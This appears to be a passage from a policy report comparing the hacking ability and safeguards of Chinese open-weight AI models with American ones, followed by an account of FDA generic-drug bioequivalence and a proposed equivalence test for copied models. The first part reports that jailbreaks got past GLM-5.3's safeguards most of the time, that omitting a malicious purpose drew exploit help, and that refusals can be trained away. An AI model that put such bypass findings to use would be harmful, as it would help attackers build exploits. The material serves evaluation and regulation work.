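| CTF Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All five models have similar scores on mathematics and science, but their hacking scores differ widely. Their scores also differ widely on PortBench, which is unrelated to hacking, so part of the apparent parity comes from benchmarks that have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. Published benchmarks can also leak into a model's training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private.

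CAISI also combined the benchmarks into a single score. It assumed that model i solves task j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty, and it chose the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it about 91% of the time.

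By this measure, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in hacking ability. It lagged by six months overall but four in hacking, the opposite of K3's pattern. K3's position on the hacking chart is less certain than the others because the institutes had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, came closer to K3's pattern when CAISI tested it in November 2025. On the MMLU-Pro exam it scored 89.3%, against 89.8% for GPT-5 and 90.2% for Opus 4. On CVE-Bench, one of two hacking tests, it scored 50.5%, against 65.6% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Opus 4. On the other, Cybench, it scored 40.0%, far below GPT-5's 73.5% but closer to Opus 4's 46.9%.

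DeepSeek's models have trailed more evenly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they lagged American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a smaller gap on short hacking tasks, where V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. But V4 Pro did worse on the network attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model when released.

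A copy's general benchmark scores are a poor guide to its hacking ability. A regulator who judged hacking ability from matching scores on general benchmarks would have overestimated K3 and slightly underestimated GLM-5.2. Underestimating is the more dangerous error, but testing hacking ability directly avoids both.

### What the safeguards stopped

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in more detail than the two institutes tested K3's. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that didn't state such a purpose. Security professionals do the same work legitimately, so refusing isn't always the right response, but an attacker could get the same help by leaving out the reason for a request.

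GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did with their filters on, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. None of the assessments of K3, GLM-5.2 or K2 Thinking measured how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

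DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused requests in the British tests, but the refusals did not persist. UK AISI described its tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking contains no misuse results. CAISI did test for political censorship, and found the model heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were months behind the leading American models, but weak safeguards are a problem even in copies that lag the frontier. A weaker model can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that blocks the request, particularly if it is cheap enough to run repeatedly. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

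The American models' trained refusals do not seem to stop them from building exploits either. For its capability tests, CAISI left the model-level safeguards in place on every model and switched off only the system-level safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All three built exploits better than GLM-5.2 did. For this kind of task, the filters around the model appear to provide most of the public's protection. Even a copy that perfectly reproduced such a model's trained behavior would probably not refuse to build exploits.

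### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most important official result since August is CAISI's finding on 17 September that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

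Private tests also show that GLM-5.3 is a large improvement. Z.ai itself reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model.

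GLM-5.3 may have overtaken one of its alleged sources on ExploitBench. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% when CAISI ran the benchmark, while Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai and CAISI may have set up the benchmark differently, and GPT-5.5 was not the only alleged source. If the difference is real, GPT-5.5's test results would have understated the danger of GLM-5.3.

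Z.ai said that it would limit the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners and that it had added safeguards against malicious requests. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested those safeguards. They report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a stake in the result, so an independent repeat would be useful. Z.ai has also published the model's weights, and vetting can only control access through its own service.

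AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. The company announced the change on 24 October, along with a plan to publish the weights. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot's launch post explains how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and then deliberately reduced it. This may be a better safeguard for an open-weight model than refusals, because a user who removes the refusals gets the full ability back. It is unclear whether the reduction worked, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro.

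### Distillation as an explanation

None of these tests can show that distillation caused a model's strengths or weaknesses. Showing that would require training the same model twice, once with the source model's answers and once without, as researchers do in small experiments. Only the developer could do this for K3, and it would be very expensive.

The Decoder proposed that distillation explains K3's uneven benchmark results. Because Anthropic's filters withhold answers about advanced hacking, a copy of Claude would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench. This explanation is plausible and fits Zhipu's reported failure to distil Fable's hacking skills.

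But a model could have the same profile without copying anyone. Moonshot may have spent less effort on security tasks, or the general benchmarks may be easier. GLM-5.2, also an alleged copy, was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement is also hard to reconcile with the theory, unless Z.ai got its hacking data from models with weaker filters, as Anthropic alleges, or developed the skill itself. If either happened, filters on one leading model won't reliably keep copies weak at hacking.

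The tests also cannot show that distillation caused weak safeguards, since the developer may never have tried to make the model refuse. Moonshot's decision to cut K3.1 Pro's hacking ability suggests that developers have a good deal of control over what they release. The origin of GLM-5.2's refusals is equally unclear, since Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse or the model could have picked up the behavior from another model. The tests do measure what the finished model will do, which is mainly what a regulator needs to know.

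### How fair the comparisons are

In the K3 test, the institutes disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most that each model could do. That is the right way to compare abilities, but the public can't use those models without the safeguards. If the institutes had tested the public versions, the gap between K3 and the American models would probably have been smaller, and K3 might have come out ahead on some tasks. The result therefore supports the claim that K3 is less capable, but it doesn't show that K3 is less useful to a criminal.

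The Chinese models' scores are best read as minimums. UK AISI said it had not tailored its methods to the open-weight models and had probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, although anyone who runs the model on their own servers can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

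The K3 test was also narrow, because the way K3 was hosted let UK AISI and CAISI run only part of their usual set of tests. Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and reported strong results on short, well-defined security tasks (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). The two findings are compatible, since a model can solve individual problems well and still fail at long attacks or the hardest exploits. UK AISI planned to test K3 again once the weights were public.

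The testers also work for governments with an interest in the outcome. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has put Zhipu on its Entity List of companies subject to export restrictions. The House report cites NIST's finding on GLM-5.3 while arguing that the United States should build its own competitive open-weight models. The US government has reasons to portray Chinese models as both inferior and dangerous, and a finding of low ability and weak safeguards supports both portrayals.

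The published details give some reassurance, however. CAISI reported results in GLM-5.2's favor, including that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack the model while it worked with emails and documents. ExploitBench is public, so anyone, including Moonshot, can repeat that part of the K3 test. CAISI keeps its malicious requests and biology questions private, with good reason, because publishing them would help both attackers and developers who want to train for the test. But this means outsiders have to rely on CAISI's grading of the safeguard results.

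## How a generic drug is approved on another company's evidence

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a generic drug may rely on the evidence for its reference drug, the approved original it copies.

### The bargain of 1984

From 1962, American law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Generic makers then had to pay to repeat trials the original company had already run, and many chose not to. By 1983, only 35% of the top-selling brand-name drugs with expired patents had a generic competitor, according to the University of Connecticut School of Pharmacy's *LAW* (2025), a training course for pharmacists.

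The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created a shorter route to approval, the abbreviated new drug application. FDA explains to applicants that this application relies on the agency's own finding that the reference drug is safe and effective. The generic's maker therefore doesn't need the original company's consent or access to its trial data, which FDA has already reviewed.

This saves a lot of work. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years and $1 billion to $2 billion to develop, and its largest trials enrol about 1,000 patients. Davit, Nwakama and colleagues (2009) report in *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* that most studies comparing a generic with its original enrol 24 to 36 people.

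In return, the original drugs' makers received extra time without competition. The Act can extend a patent by up to five years to make up for time lost to testing and review. A drug with a new active ingredient also gets five years of exclusivity, during which FDA will not normally accept an application for a generic. An improvement that needed new clinical trials, such as a slow-release version, gets three years. Generic makers gained the right to begin testing before the patent expires, and the first to challenge a patent can get 180 days without competition from other generics.

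The reward for being first also encouraged cheating. On the day the Act took effect, staff from Bolar Pharmaceuticals handed FDA 40 applications, all of which were fraudulent, according to the University of Connecticut School of Pharmacy. A congressional investigation uncovered widespread bribery and false data, and only about six of the 39 generic companies it examined escaped criminal or regulatory penalties. FDA then tested 2,500 samples of the most prescribed generics, found that fewer than 1% failed, and began inspecting companies before approval to check their data. An abbreviated application depends heavily on one or two small studies that the applicant pays for, so a false result does more damage than it would among several large trials.

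### What a generic shares with the original

Ibrahim's *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA) Approval Process* explains that a generic must generally have the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form, route of administration, conditions of use and labelling as its reference drug. Inactive ingredients, such as binders and coatings, can differ. The labelling rule later became important in lawsuits over injuries from generics.

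The generic's maker cannot rely on the original company's evidence about manufacturing. It must describe how it makes and purifies the ingredient, how stable the product is, and how it controls the identity, strength, quality and purity of each batch. FDA holds both companies to the same manufacturing standards.

| Evidence | Original drug | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, manufacturing and quality tests | Required | Required |
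| Labelling and factory inspections | Required | Required |
| Animal studies | Required | Relies on FDA's earlier finding |
| Clinical trials of safety and effectiveness | Required | Relies on FDA's earlier finding |
| Bioequivalence to the reference drug | Does not apply | Required |

Bioequivalence means that the two products show no significant difference in how fast and how fully the active ingredient reaches the body. Two tablets can contain the same amount of the same chemical and still release it differently. The abbreviated route assumes that if the ingredient's concentrations in the blood match over time, its effects should match too.

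### The bioequivalence test

In the usual study, healthy adults take a single dose of one product and, after the drug has left their bodies, a single dose of the other. Half take the generic first. Researchers draw blood repeatedly after each dose and plot the concentration of the drug over time. They then compare the two products' total exposure, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), and their peak concentration (Cmax).

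Comparing the products within the same person removes much of the difference between people. Total exposure follows the formula

AUC = F × D / (V × k),

where F is the fraction of the drug that the body absorbs, D is the dose, V is the volume in which the drug spreads out, and k is the rate at which the body eliminates it. Someone who takes the same dose of both products has roughly the same V and k each time. Dividing one AUC by the other therefore leaves the ratio of the two absorbed fractions, which is what the manufacturer can affect. Statisticians work with the logarithms of these measurements, which turn ratios into differences, and convert the average back at the end. The result is a ratio of geometric means.

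A generic passes if the 90% confidence interval for this ratio lies entirely between 80% and 125%, for both total exposure and peak concentration. The limits come from a judgment by FDA's medical experts that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration makes no clinical difference. This 20% is the equivalence margin, the largest difference treated as unimportant. The generic must deliver at least 80% as much drug as the original, and the original must deliver at least 80% as much as the generic. The second condition sets the upper limit at 125%, because 1 divided by 0.80 is 1.25.

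The interval is a compact way of running two one-sided tests. If R is the true ratio, the applicant has to reject both of these hypotheses at the 5% level:

R ≤ 0.80 (the generic delivers too little)

R ≥ 1.25 (the generic delivers too much).

Rejecting both hypotheses is equivalent to the 90% confidence interval fitting inside the limits. A generic whose true average is at either limit has less than a 5% chance of passing.

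The whole confidence interval must fall within the limits, so the observed average must lie well inside them. Davit and colleagues cite an estimate that a product is unlikely to pass if its average differs from the original's by more than 12% or 13%. The limits do not allow generics to differ from the original by 20% or 25%, though people often read them that way.

### A worked example

Suppose that 24 people complete a two-period study and that the generic's total exposure averages 95% of the original's. The interval is

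exp[ln(r) ± t × s × √(2/n)],

where r is the observed ratio, n is the number of people, and t is a value from statistical tables, 1.717 for 24 people. The last term, s, depends on within-subject variation, which is how much the same person's result changes from one dose to the next. If that variation is CV, as a share of the average, then s = √ln(1 + CV²).

With variation of 20%, s is 0.198 and the term after the ± sign is 0.098. The logarithm of 0.95 is −0.051, so the interval runs from −0.149 to 0.047. Converting back from logarithms gives 86.1% to 104.8%, so the generic passes. The table gives the results for the same observed ratio at higher variation.

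| Within-subject variation | People | Observed ratio | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 95% | 86.1% to 104.8% | Pass |
| 40% | 24 | 95% | 78.5% to 115.0% | Fail |
| 40% | 30 | 95% | 80.2% to 112.5% | Pass |

The law requires the maker of a generic to rule out a difference that matters. The second product fails because its maker hasn't done this, even though nobody has shown that the product differs from the original. With six more volunteers, it would have passed if the averages and the variation had stayed the same.

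FDA at first tested whether the two products differed significantly, and treated them as equivalent if they did not. All three results in the table would have passed, since every interval includes 100%. Davit and colleagues explain that a large difference could go undetected if the measurements varied enough. A product could also fail over a tiny difference if the measurements were very consistent. FDA next required each study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, but studies of highly variable drugs could then fail however closely the averages matched. The two one-sided tests solved both problems by requiring evidence that the difference is small enough.

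### How close approved generics are

Davit and colleagues, who worked at FDA, collected 2,070 studies supporting generic tablets and capsules approved from 1996 to 2007. The average difference from the original drug was 3.56% for total exposure and 4.35% for peak concentration. In nearly 98% of the studies, total exposure differed by less than 10%. Some generics were higher than the original and others lower, and the average ratio was 1.00.

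These figures show that approved generics don't cluster near the limits, but they can't tell us how often copies fail, because the researchers included only studies that had passed. Until July 2009, applicants did not have to submit failed studies, so a company could run several and send FDA the best one. Davit and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell how many failed studies were missing.

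Evidence from patients is mostly reassuring. Davit and colleagues summarise a review of 47 studies that found generic and original heart drugs similar in nearly all clinical outcomes. Among 49,673 users of the blood-pressure drug metoprolol, hospital admissions for serious heart problems did not differ between those taking the generic and those taking the original. But some of 975 Israeli patients who switched to a generic form of the blood thinner warfarin needed higher doses afterwards, and the American Academy of Neurology opposed switching epilepsy patients to generics without their doctor's approval.

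### Budeprion XL 300 mg

Budeprion XL, made by Impax and sold by Teva, was a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, which releases the drug bupropion slowly so that patients can take it once a day. FDA approved the 300 mg tablet in December 2006 without a study of that tablet in people. Because high doses of bupropion can cause seizures, Impax tested the 150 mg tablet on volunteers instead. FDA's guidance at the time allowed Impax to extrapolate the result to 300 mg.

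FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence* gives the results for the 150 mg tablet.

| Measure | Generic compared with original | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure, fasting | 98% | 91.9% to 104.4% |
| Peak concentration, fasting | 89% | 80.3% to 98.2% |
| Total exposure, after food | 108% | 101.4% to 115.4% |
| Peak concentration, after food | 110% | 103.2% to 118.0% |

The generic tablet passed every test, though its peak blood level in the fasting test cleared the lower limit by only 0.3 points. But bupropion peaked in the blood after 2 to 3 hours with the generic and after 5 to 6 hours with the original. FDA looks at this timing but sets no limit on it, partly because the measured time depends on when researchers draw blood.

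In the first half of 2007, the FDA received 85 reports from patients who had problems after switching to Budeprion, 78 of whom said their treatment had become less effective. More than half of those who switched back reported improvement. In April 2008, the agency concluded that the generic was equivalent and that the natural course of depression explained the complaints. In clinical trials, between 5% and 8% of patients relapsed within a month despite continued treatment, so if 10,000 people switched in a month, 500 to 800 would relapse anyway.

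The calculation was reasonable, but it couldn't settle the question, because a faulty tablet could produce that many complaints just as ordinary relapse could. Comparing complaint rates between different versions of the drug would have been more informative. The agency eventually concluded that the complaints seemed to involve the Impax and Teva product in particular, and asked the companies to test the 300 mg tablet directly, including on patients who had complained. According to FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013), the companies began a study but abandoned it in late 2011 because they couldn't recruit enough affected patients.

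By then FDA had decided to pay for its own study in 24 healthy volunteers. The results, which arrived in August 2012, showed that the 300 mg tablet did not release bupropion at the same rate or to the same extent as Wellbutrin XL. The following month, almost six years after the tablet's approval, FDA asked Impax to withdraw it. Psychiatric News' *FDA Revokes Approval of 300 mg Generic* (2012) quotes the agency's admission that "a less-cautious approach" could have produced the data earlier.

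FDA had approved four other 300 mg generics by the same extrapolation, and now asked their makers for direct studies. Three products passed, but Watson's failed, and the company withdrew it in 2013. Pink Sheet's *Watson's Bupropion XL Undone By Outlier Patient, Bankrupt CRO* (2013) attributed the failure to one unusual patient and the bankruptcy of the research contractor, so it may be weaker evidence of a problem with the tablet than Budeprion's failure was. Still, for two of the five products, direct testing did not support the claim that FDA had accepted from the 150 mg results.

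The cause of Budeprion's failure remained uncertain. FDA suggested that the generic's different design released the drug earlier in the gut, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Now-Withdrawn Antidepressant's Bioequivalency*. Earlier release would fit the early peak in the 150 mg study. FDA found no new safety problem, but some patients may have been taking an antidepressant that didn't work properly for them.

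### The generic versions of Concerta

The makers of generic Concerta tested the right tablets, but the standard measures did not detect how their products differed from the original. Concerta contains methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It releases some of the drug immediately and the rest over the day, so that a child who takes it before school still benefits in the late afternoon. The standard measures, total exposure and peak concentration, give little information about when the rest of the drug enters the blood.

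FDA approved a generic version of Concerta from Mallinckrodt in December 2012 and another from Kudco, later part of Kremers Urban, in July 2013. Both met the standard FDA had set for such generics after consulting an advisory committee. Patients soon complained that the effect wore off too early. Between May 2013 and June 2014, FDA received nearly 200 such reports about Mallinckrodt's product and over 100 about Kudco's, according to its *Questions and Answers Regarding Methylphenidate Hydrochloride Extended Release Tablets (generic Concerta)*.

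This time FDA had a good comparison, an authorised generic sold by Actavis. Janssen, the maker of Concerta, produced it, and it was identical to Concerta except for its name. FDA's *Mallinckrodt Pharmaceuticals; Proposal To Withdraw Approval of an Abbreviated New Drug Application* (2016) reports 88 complaints of treatment failure per 100,000 person-years for Mallinckrodt's product and 7 for the authorised generic. Patients taking either product knew they weren't getting the brand, so distrust of generics could not easily explain the twelvefold difference.

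The agency then used the data Mallinckrodt had submitted for approval to examine exposure between 7 and 12 hours after the dose. The 90% interval was 64.4% to 72.5%, far below the limit. In FDA's own study of another strength, which 24 people completed, the interval for the same hours was 61.0% to 70.5%. Every other measure passed. A computer model based on the original data predicted that the drug would be about 21% less effective than Concerta 10 hours after the dose, with individual results ranging from 44% less effective to 9% more effective.

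In November 2014 FDA changed its rating of both products from AB (equivalent) to BX (insufficient data). Doctors could still prescribe them, but FDA no longer recommended that pharmacists automatically substitute them for Concerta. The agency revised its test to reflect the timing of the drug's effect, and gave the companies six months to pass it or withdraw their products. They did neither, and in October 2016 FDA proposed to cancel both approvals. It argued that without evidence of bioequivalence, there is no basis for applying the finding about Concerta to a copy.

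Later copies have undergone the more detailed comparison. *Methylphenidate Multiphasic Release Tablet* describes a Brazilian product, Consiv, that matched Concerta in separate periods of the day, including 7 to 12 hours after a dose on an empty stomach.

FDA found the Budeprion and Concerta problems through complaints about drugs already on sale, which is one reason generic makers have reporting duties after approval. A bioequivalence test covers only the strength, conditions and measurements its designers chose. For example, Davit and colleagues describe a generic liquid form of the transplant drug cyclosporine that was equivalent to the original in water but not in apple juice.

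### When 20% is the wrong margin

A 20% margin suits most drugs, but some have a narrow range between a dose that is too weak and one that is toxic. One is tacrolimus, which stops the body rejecting a transplanted organ. FDA tightened its recommended test for tacrolimus after generics had reached the market. Pink Sheet reports that further studies suggested Accord's version could deliver higher concentrations than the original, and that FDA downgraded the Accord version's rating. FDA found no problem with five other tacrolimus generics.

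A tighter margin would make it much harder for products to pass. If the margin were 10% instead of 20%, the limits would be 90% and 111%, and even the first product in the worked example would fail. Its maker would have to run a larger study, reformulate the product or give up.

FDA can also require manufacturers to control a drug's potency more tightly. After complaints about levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, the agency narrowed the permitted potency range for all levothyroxine tablets, including the original brands. The tablets on sale varied in potency, a problem that a single comparison of a generic with its original would not have fixed.

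Highly variable drugs create the opposite difficulty. The same person can absorb quite different amounts on different days, so even a perfect copy may need an impractically large study to pass. FDA lets applicants widen the limits in proportion to the reference drug's variability, as long as the average ratio also stays within a set range. The justification is that patients already tolerate large swings in concentration with the original. A drug that was both highly variable and dangerous at slightly high doses would probably not have been approved.

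### Biosimilars

The abbreviated route works best for small molecules that a chemist can reproduce exactly. Biological drugs, such as antibodies, are large molecules that companies make in living cells. Even two batches from the same factory vary slightly, and a competitor uses its own cells and process, so it cannot show, as a generic maker can, that its active ingredient is the same.

Congress created a separate approval route for biosimilars in 2010. The law requires a biosimilar to be "highly similar" to the reference product, apart from minor differences in clinically inactive components (quoted in Alston & Bird, 2025). The maker must also show that there is no clinically meaningful difference in safety, purity or potency. It still relies partly on FDA's finding about the original but must provide more of its own evidence than a generic maker.

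Testing a biosimilar begins with a detailed laboratory comparison of its structure and function with those of the original drug. A study in people then compares how the body absorbs and eliminates the two drugs, much like a bioequivalence study. The maker also assesses immunogenicity, the drug's tendency to provoke an immune reaction. Until recently, FDA usually expected a comparative efficacy study as well, in which patients take either the biosimilar or the original and doctors compare the results. This study takes one to three years and costs about $24 million, according to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026).

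FDA now proposes to drop that last study in most cases. Its October 2025 draft guidance states that a comparative efficacy study "may not be necessary" for many therapeutic proteins if the other evidence resolves the remaining uncertainty. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's fast-evolving biosimilar and interchangeability frameworks* reports the agency's reasoning that modern laboratory methods may detect relevant differences better than a clinical trial can. Patients respond differently to the same drug for many reasons, and this variation can easily hide a small difference between two products.

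The exceptions are mostly products for which a blood test would be uninformative. RAPS's *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements* mentions drugs that act locally, and Jones Day's *FDA Biosimilar Playbook Merging Biosimilarity with Interchangeability* (2025) gives the example of drugs injected into the eye. If little of the drug reaches the bloodstream, matching blood concentrations don't show that the two products will have the same effect in the part of the body being treated.

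In March 2026, the agency issued a draft that would also reduce the studies of absorption and elimination. It estimates that this could cut the cost of these studies by up to half, or about $20 million for each product. RAPS's *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study* reports that the agency has also withdrawn its 2015 guidance on demonstrating biosimilarity because the guidance no longer reflects its thinking.

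Pharmacists can generally substitute an AB-rated generic without asking the doctor, but they can do the same with a biosimilar only if FDA has also designated it interchangeable. Companies have often supported that designation with switching studies, which move patients back and forth between the biosimilar and the original drug. FDA wants to remove most of those studies too.

PhRMA, the trade association for companies that make original drugs, accepts only part of this. It wants FDA to keep efficacy studies for new and complex products, such as antibodies that bind to several targets or carry a toxic drug to a tumour (RAPS, 2026). Its members would gain from slower competition, but these molecules have more parts that could differ, and laboratories have less experience judging which differences affect patients. The proposals were still in draft as of August 2026, so FDA could still change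 which products need an efficacy study (Schoenthaler, 2026, *FAQ*).

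## Whether equivalence to the source could replace a copy's own evaluation

The maker of a generic drug avoids most clinical trials by showing that its product matches one the FDA has approved. Similarly, the maker of a copied model could ask to rely on the source developer's dangerous-capability evaluations, instead of running its own, if it shows that the copy is no more dangerous than the source. The EU has a narrow rule of this kind for models that are "similarly safe" to one a company has already assessed.

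### The case for a shorter route

Dangerous-capability evaluations can be expensive, especially when they involve people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether a model helped non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For most of these weapon types, the researchers wanted people with a little training, such as one college chemistry course but no completed degree. One group planned an attack with the model's help, and a second used only public tools such as a search engine. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Technical and operational experts then graded the steps of each plan without knowing which group had written it. The study confirmed that the model gave material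 help only with the radiological plans.

Repeating all this for a model that can do no more than an earlier one would take up scarce experts' time, and the regulator would learn little. European law gives this argument some support. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a regulator may not demand an evaluation if a less burdensome one would be equally effective. Several of them work for the European AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They weren't discussing copies, but their reasoning suggests that a regulator couldn't insist on a full evaluation if it could learn as much by comparing the copy with its source.

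Accepting a comparison with the source in place of a full evaluation might also get more models tested. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none. For many developers, even a modest comparison with a well-tested model would be an improvement.

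The safety argument starts from the fact that the source's developer has already measured what the source can do. If the copy is no better at any dangerous task, it cannot help a criminal do anything that the source could not. On this argument, the copy adds no new hazard, so anyone who accepts the source's release should accept the copy's too.

### What the source's developer actually approved

A copy's equivalence to its source doesn't show that the copy is acceptable to release. The developer decided that the source was acceptable to release behind filters, account checks and monitoring, and a copy with the same abilities may have none of these.

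Generic drugs avoid this problem because the generic copies the labelling as well as the ingredient. The FDA's finding that a drug is safe applies to particular doses, uses and warnings, and the generic generally has to carry the same ones. If the original needs a prescription, so does the generic. A copied model may reproduce the source's ability without reproducing anything that corresponds to the label.

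A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the source can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and that its safeguards stop 98% of attempts to use it for them. About 1% of attempts then succeed. If an equally able copy has safeguards that stop only 40% of attempts, 30% succeed, which is thirty times as many. Even a copy with half the source's ability would succeed 15% of the time. (This assumes that the safeguards stop easy and hard tasks equally often.)

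Distillation reduces the average difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, but it does not require the student to reproduce whatever kept the teacher under control. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) calls this the "capability–governance asymmetry".

Evidence about the source can therefore count against a copy more easily than in its favor. If the developer found that the source model could seriously help a novice make a weapon, a regulator should presume the same of an equally capable copy. The developer's decision to release the source gives no similar reason to presume the copy is safe.

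### A two-part test

A shorter route would have to compare safeguards as well as abilities. The copy's maker would need to show, for each kind of danger, that

C_copy − C_source < m_C, and

H_copy − H_source < m_H.

C is the share of dangerous tasks a model completes when testers disable its safeguards and get it to perform as well as it can. H is the share of harmful requests for which the publicly available version of the model gives useful help. The margins, m_C and m_H, are the largest increases in C and H that a regulator would treat as unimportant.

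The copy passes if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for each difference lies below the margin. This is a non-inferiority test, which needs only one limit because a copy may acceptably be less dangerous or better protected than its source. Bioequivalence tests need two limits because a drug that delivers too little is also unacceptable.

The safeguards condition rules out most open-weight copies of closed models without any testing, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and train away the refusals. OpenAI tried this on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra training which rewarded answers to unsafe prompts could cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing the model's general ability. For a copy in that state, H is close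 to 100%. The copy could match only a source with similarly removable safeguards, such as DeepSeek's open-weight R1, whose terms permit distillation.

A regulator also has to choose the margins before seeing the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing a margin on a real requirement instead of picking a round number. Published margins vary. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, which accepted a lower dose if its results were less than 8 percentage points worse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses 2 points for AI safety benchmarks, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also uses 2 points, for the accuracy of models that make decisions, but recommends a smaller margin where a wrong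 action would have especially serious consequences.

The FDA's 20% margin rests on a medical judgement about blood concentrations, but there is no comparable judgement about how many extra points on a hacking benchmark would lead to more victims. That number probably also depends on the starting score. A copy that goes from building no working exploits to building a few has changed more than one whose score rises from 60% to 65%.

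### How many tasks the test would need

Suppose that each model attempts n tasks and succeeds on a share p of them. The 90% interval for the difference between the two models extends on either side by about

1.645 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

ExploitBench has 41 tasks, which gives a margin of error of 18 points when the success rate is near 50%. A copy that got exactly the same score as the source could therefore still be 18 points better. UK AISI's full set of 96 short hacking tasks would reduce the margin to 12 points.

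The table shows roughly how many tasks each model would have to attempt for a copy to pass, again with success near 50%.

| Margin | Tasks needed if the observed scores are identical | Tasks needed for an 80% chance of passing if the true abilities are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 34 | 78 |
| 10 points | 135 | 310 |
| 5 points | 540 | 1,240 |
| 2 points | 3,380 | 7,730 |

The figures in the last column are higher because luck affects both scores. If the two models are equally able, the copy will score above the source about half the time, and with 540 tasks and a 5-point margin, it would fail the equivalence test whenever that happened.

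Small tests are also weak evidence that a model can't do something. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/41), or about 7%, using a one-sided 95% bound. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can try many flaws.

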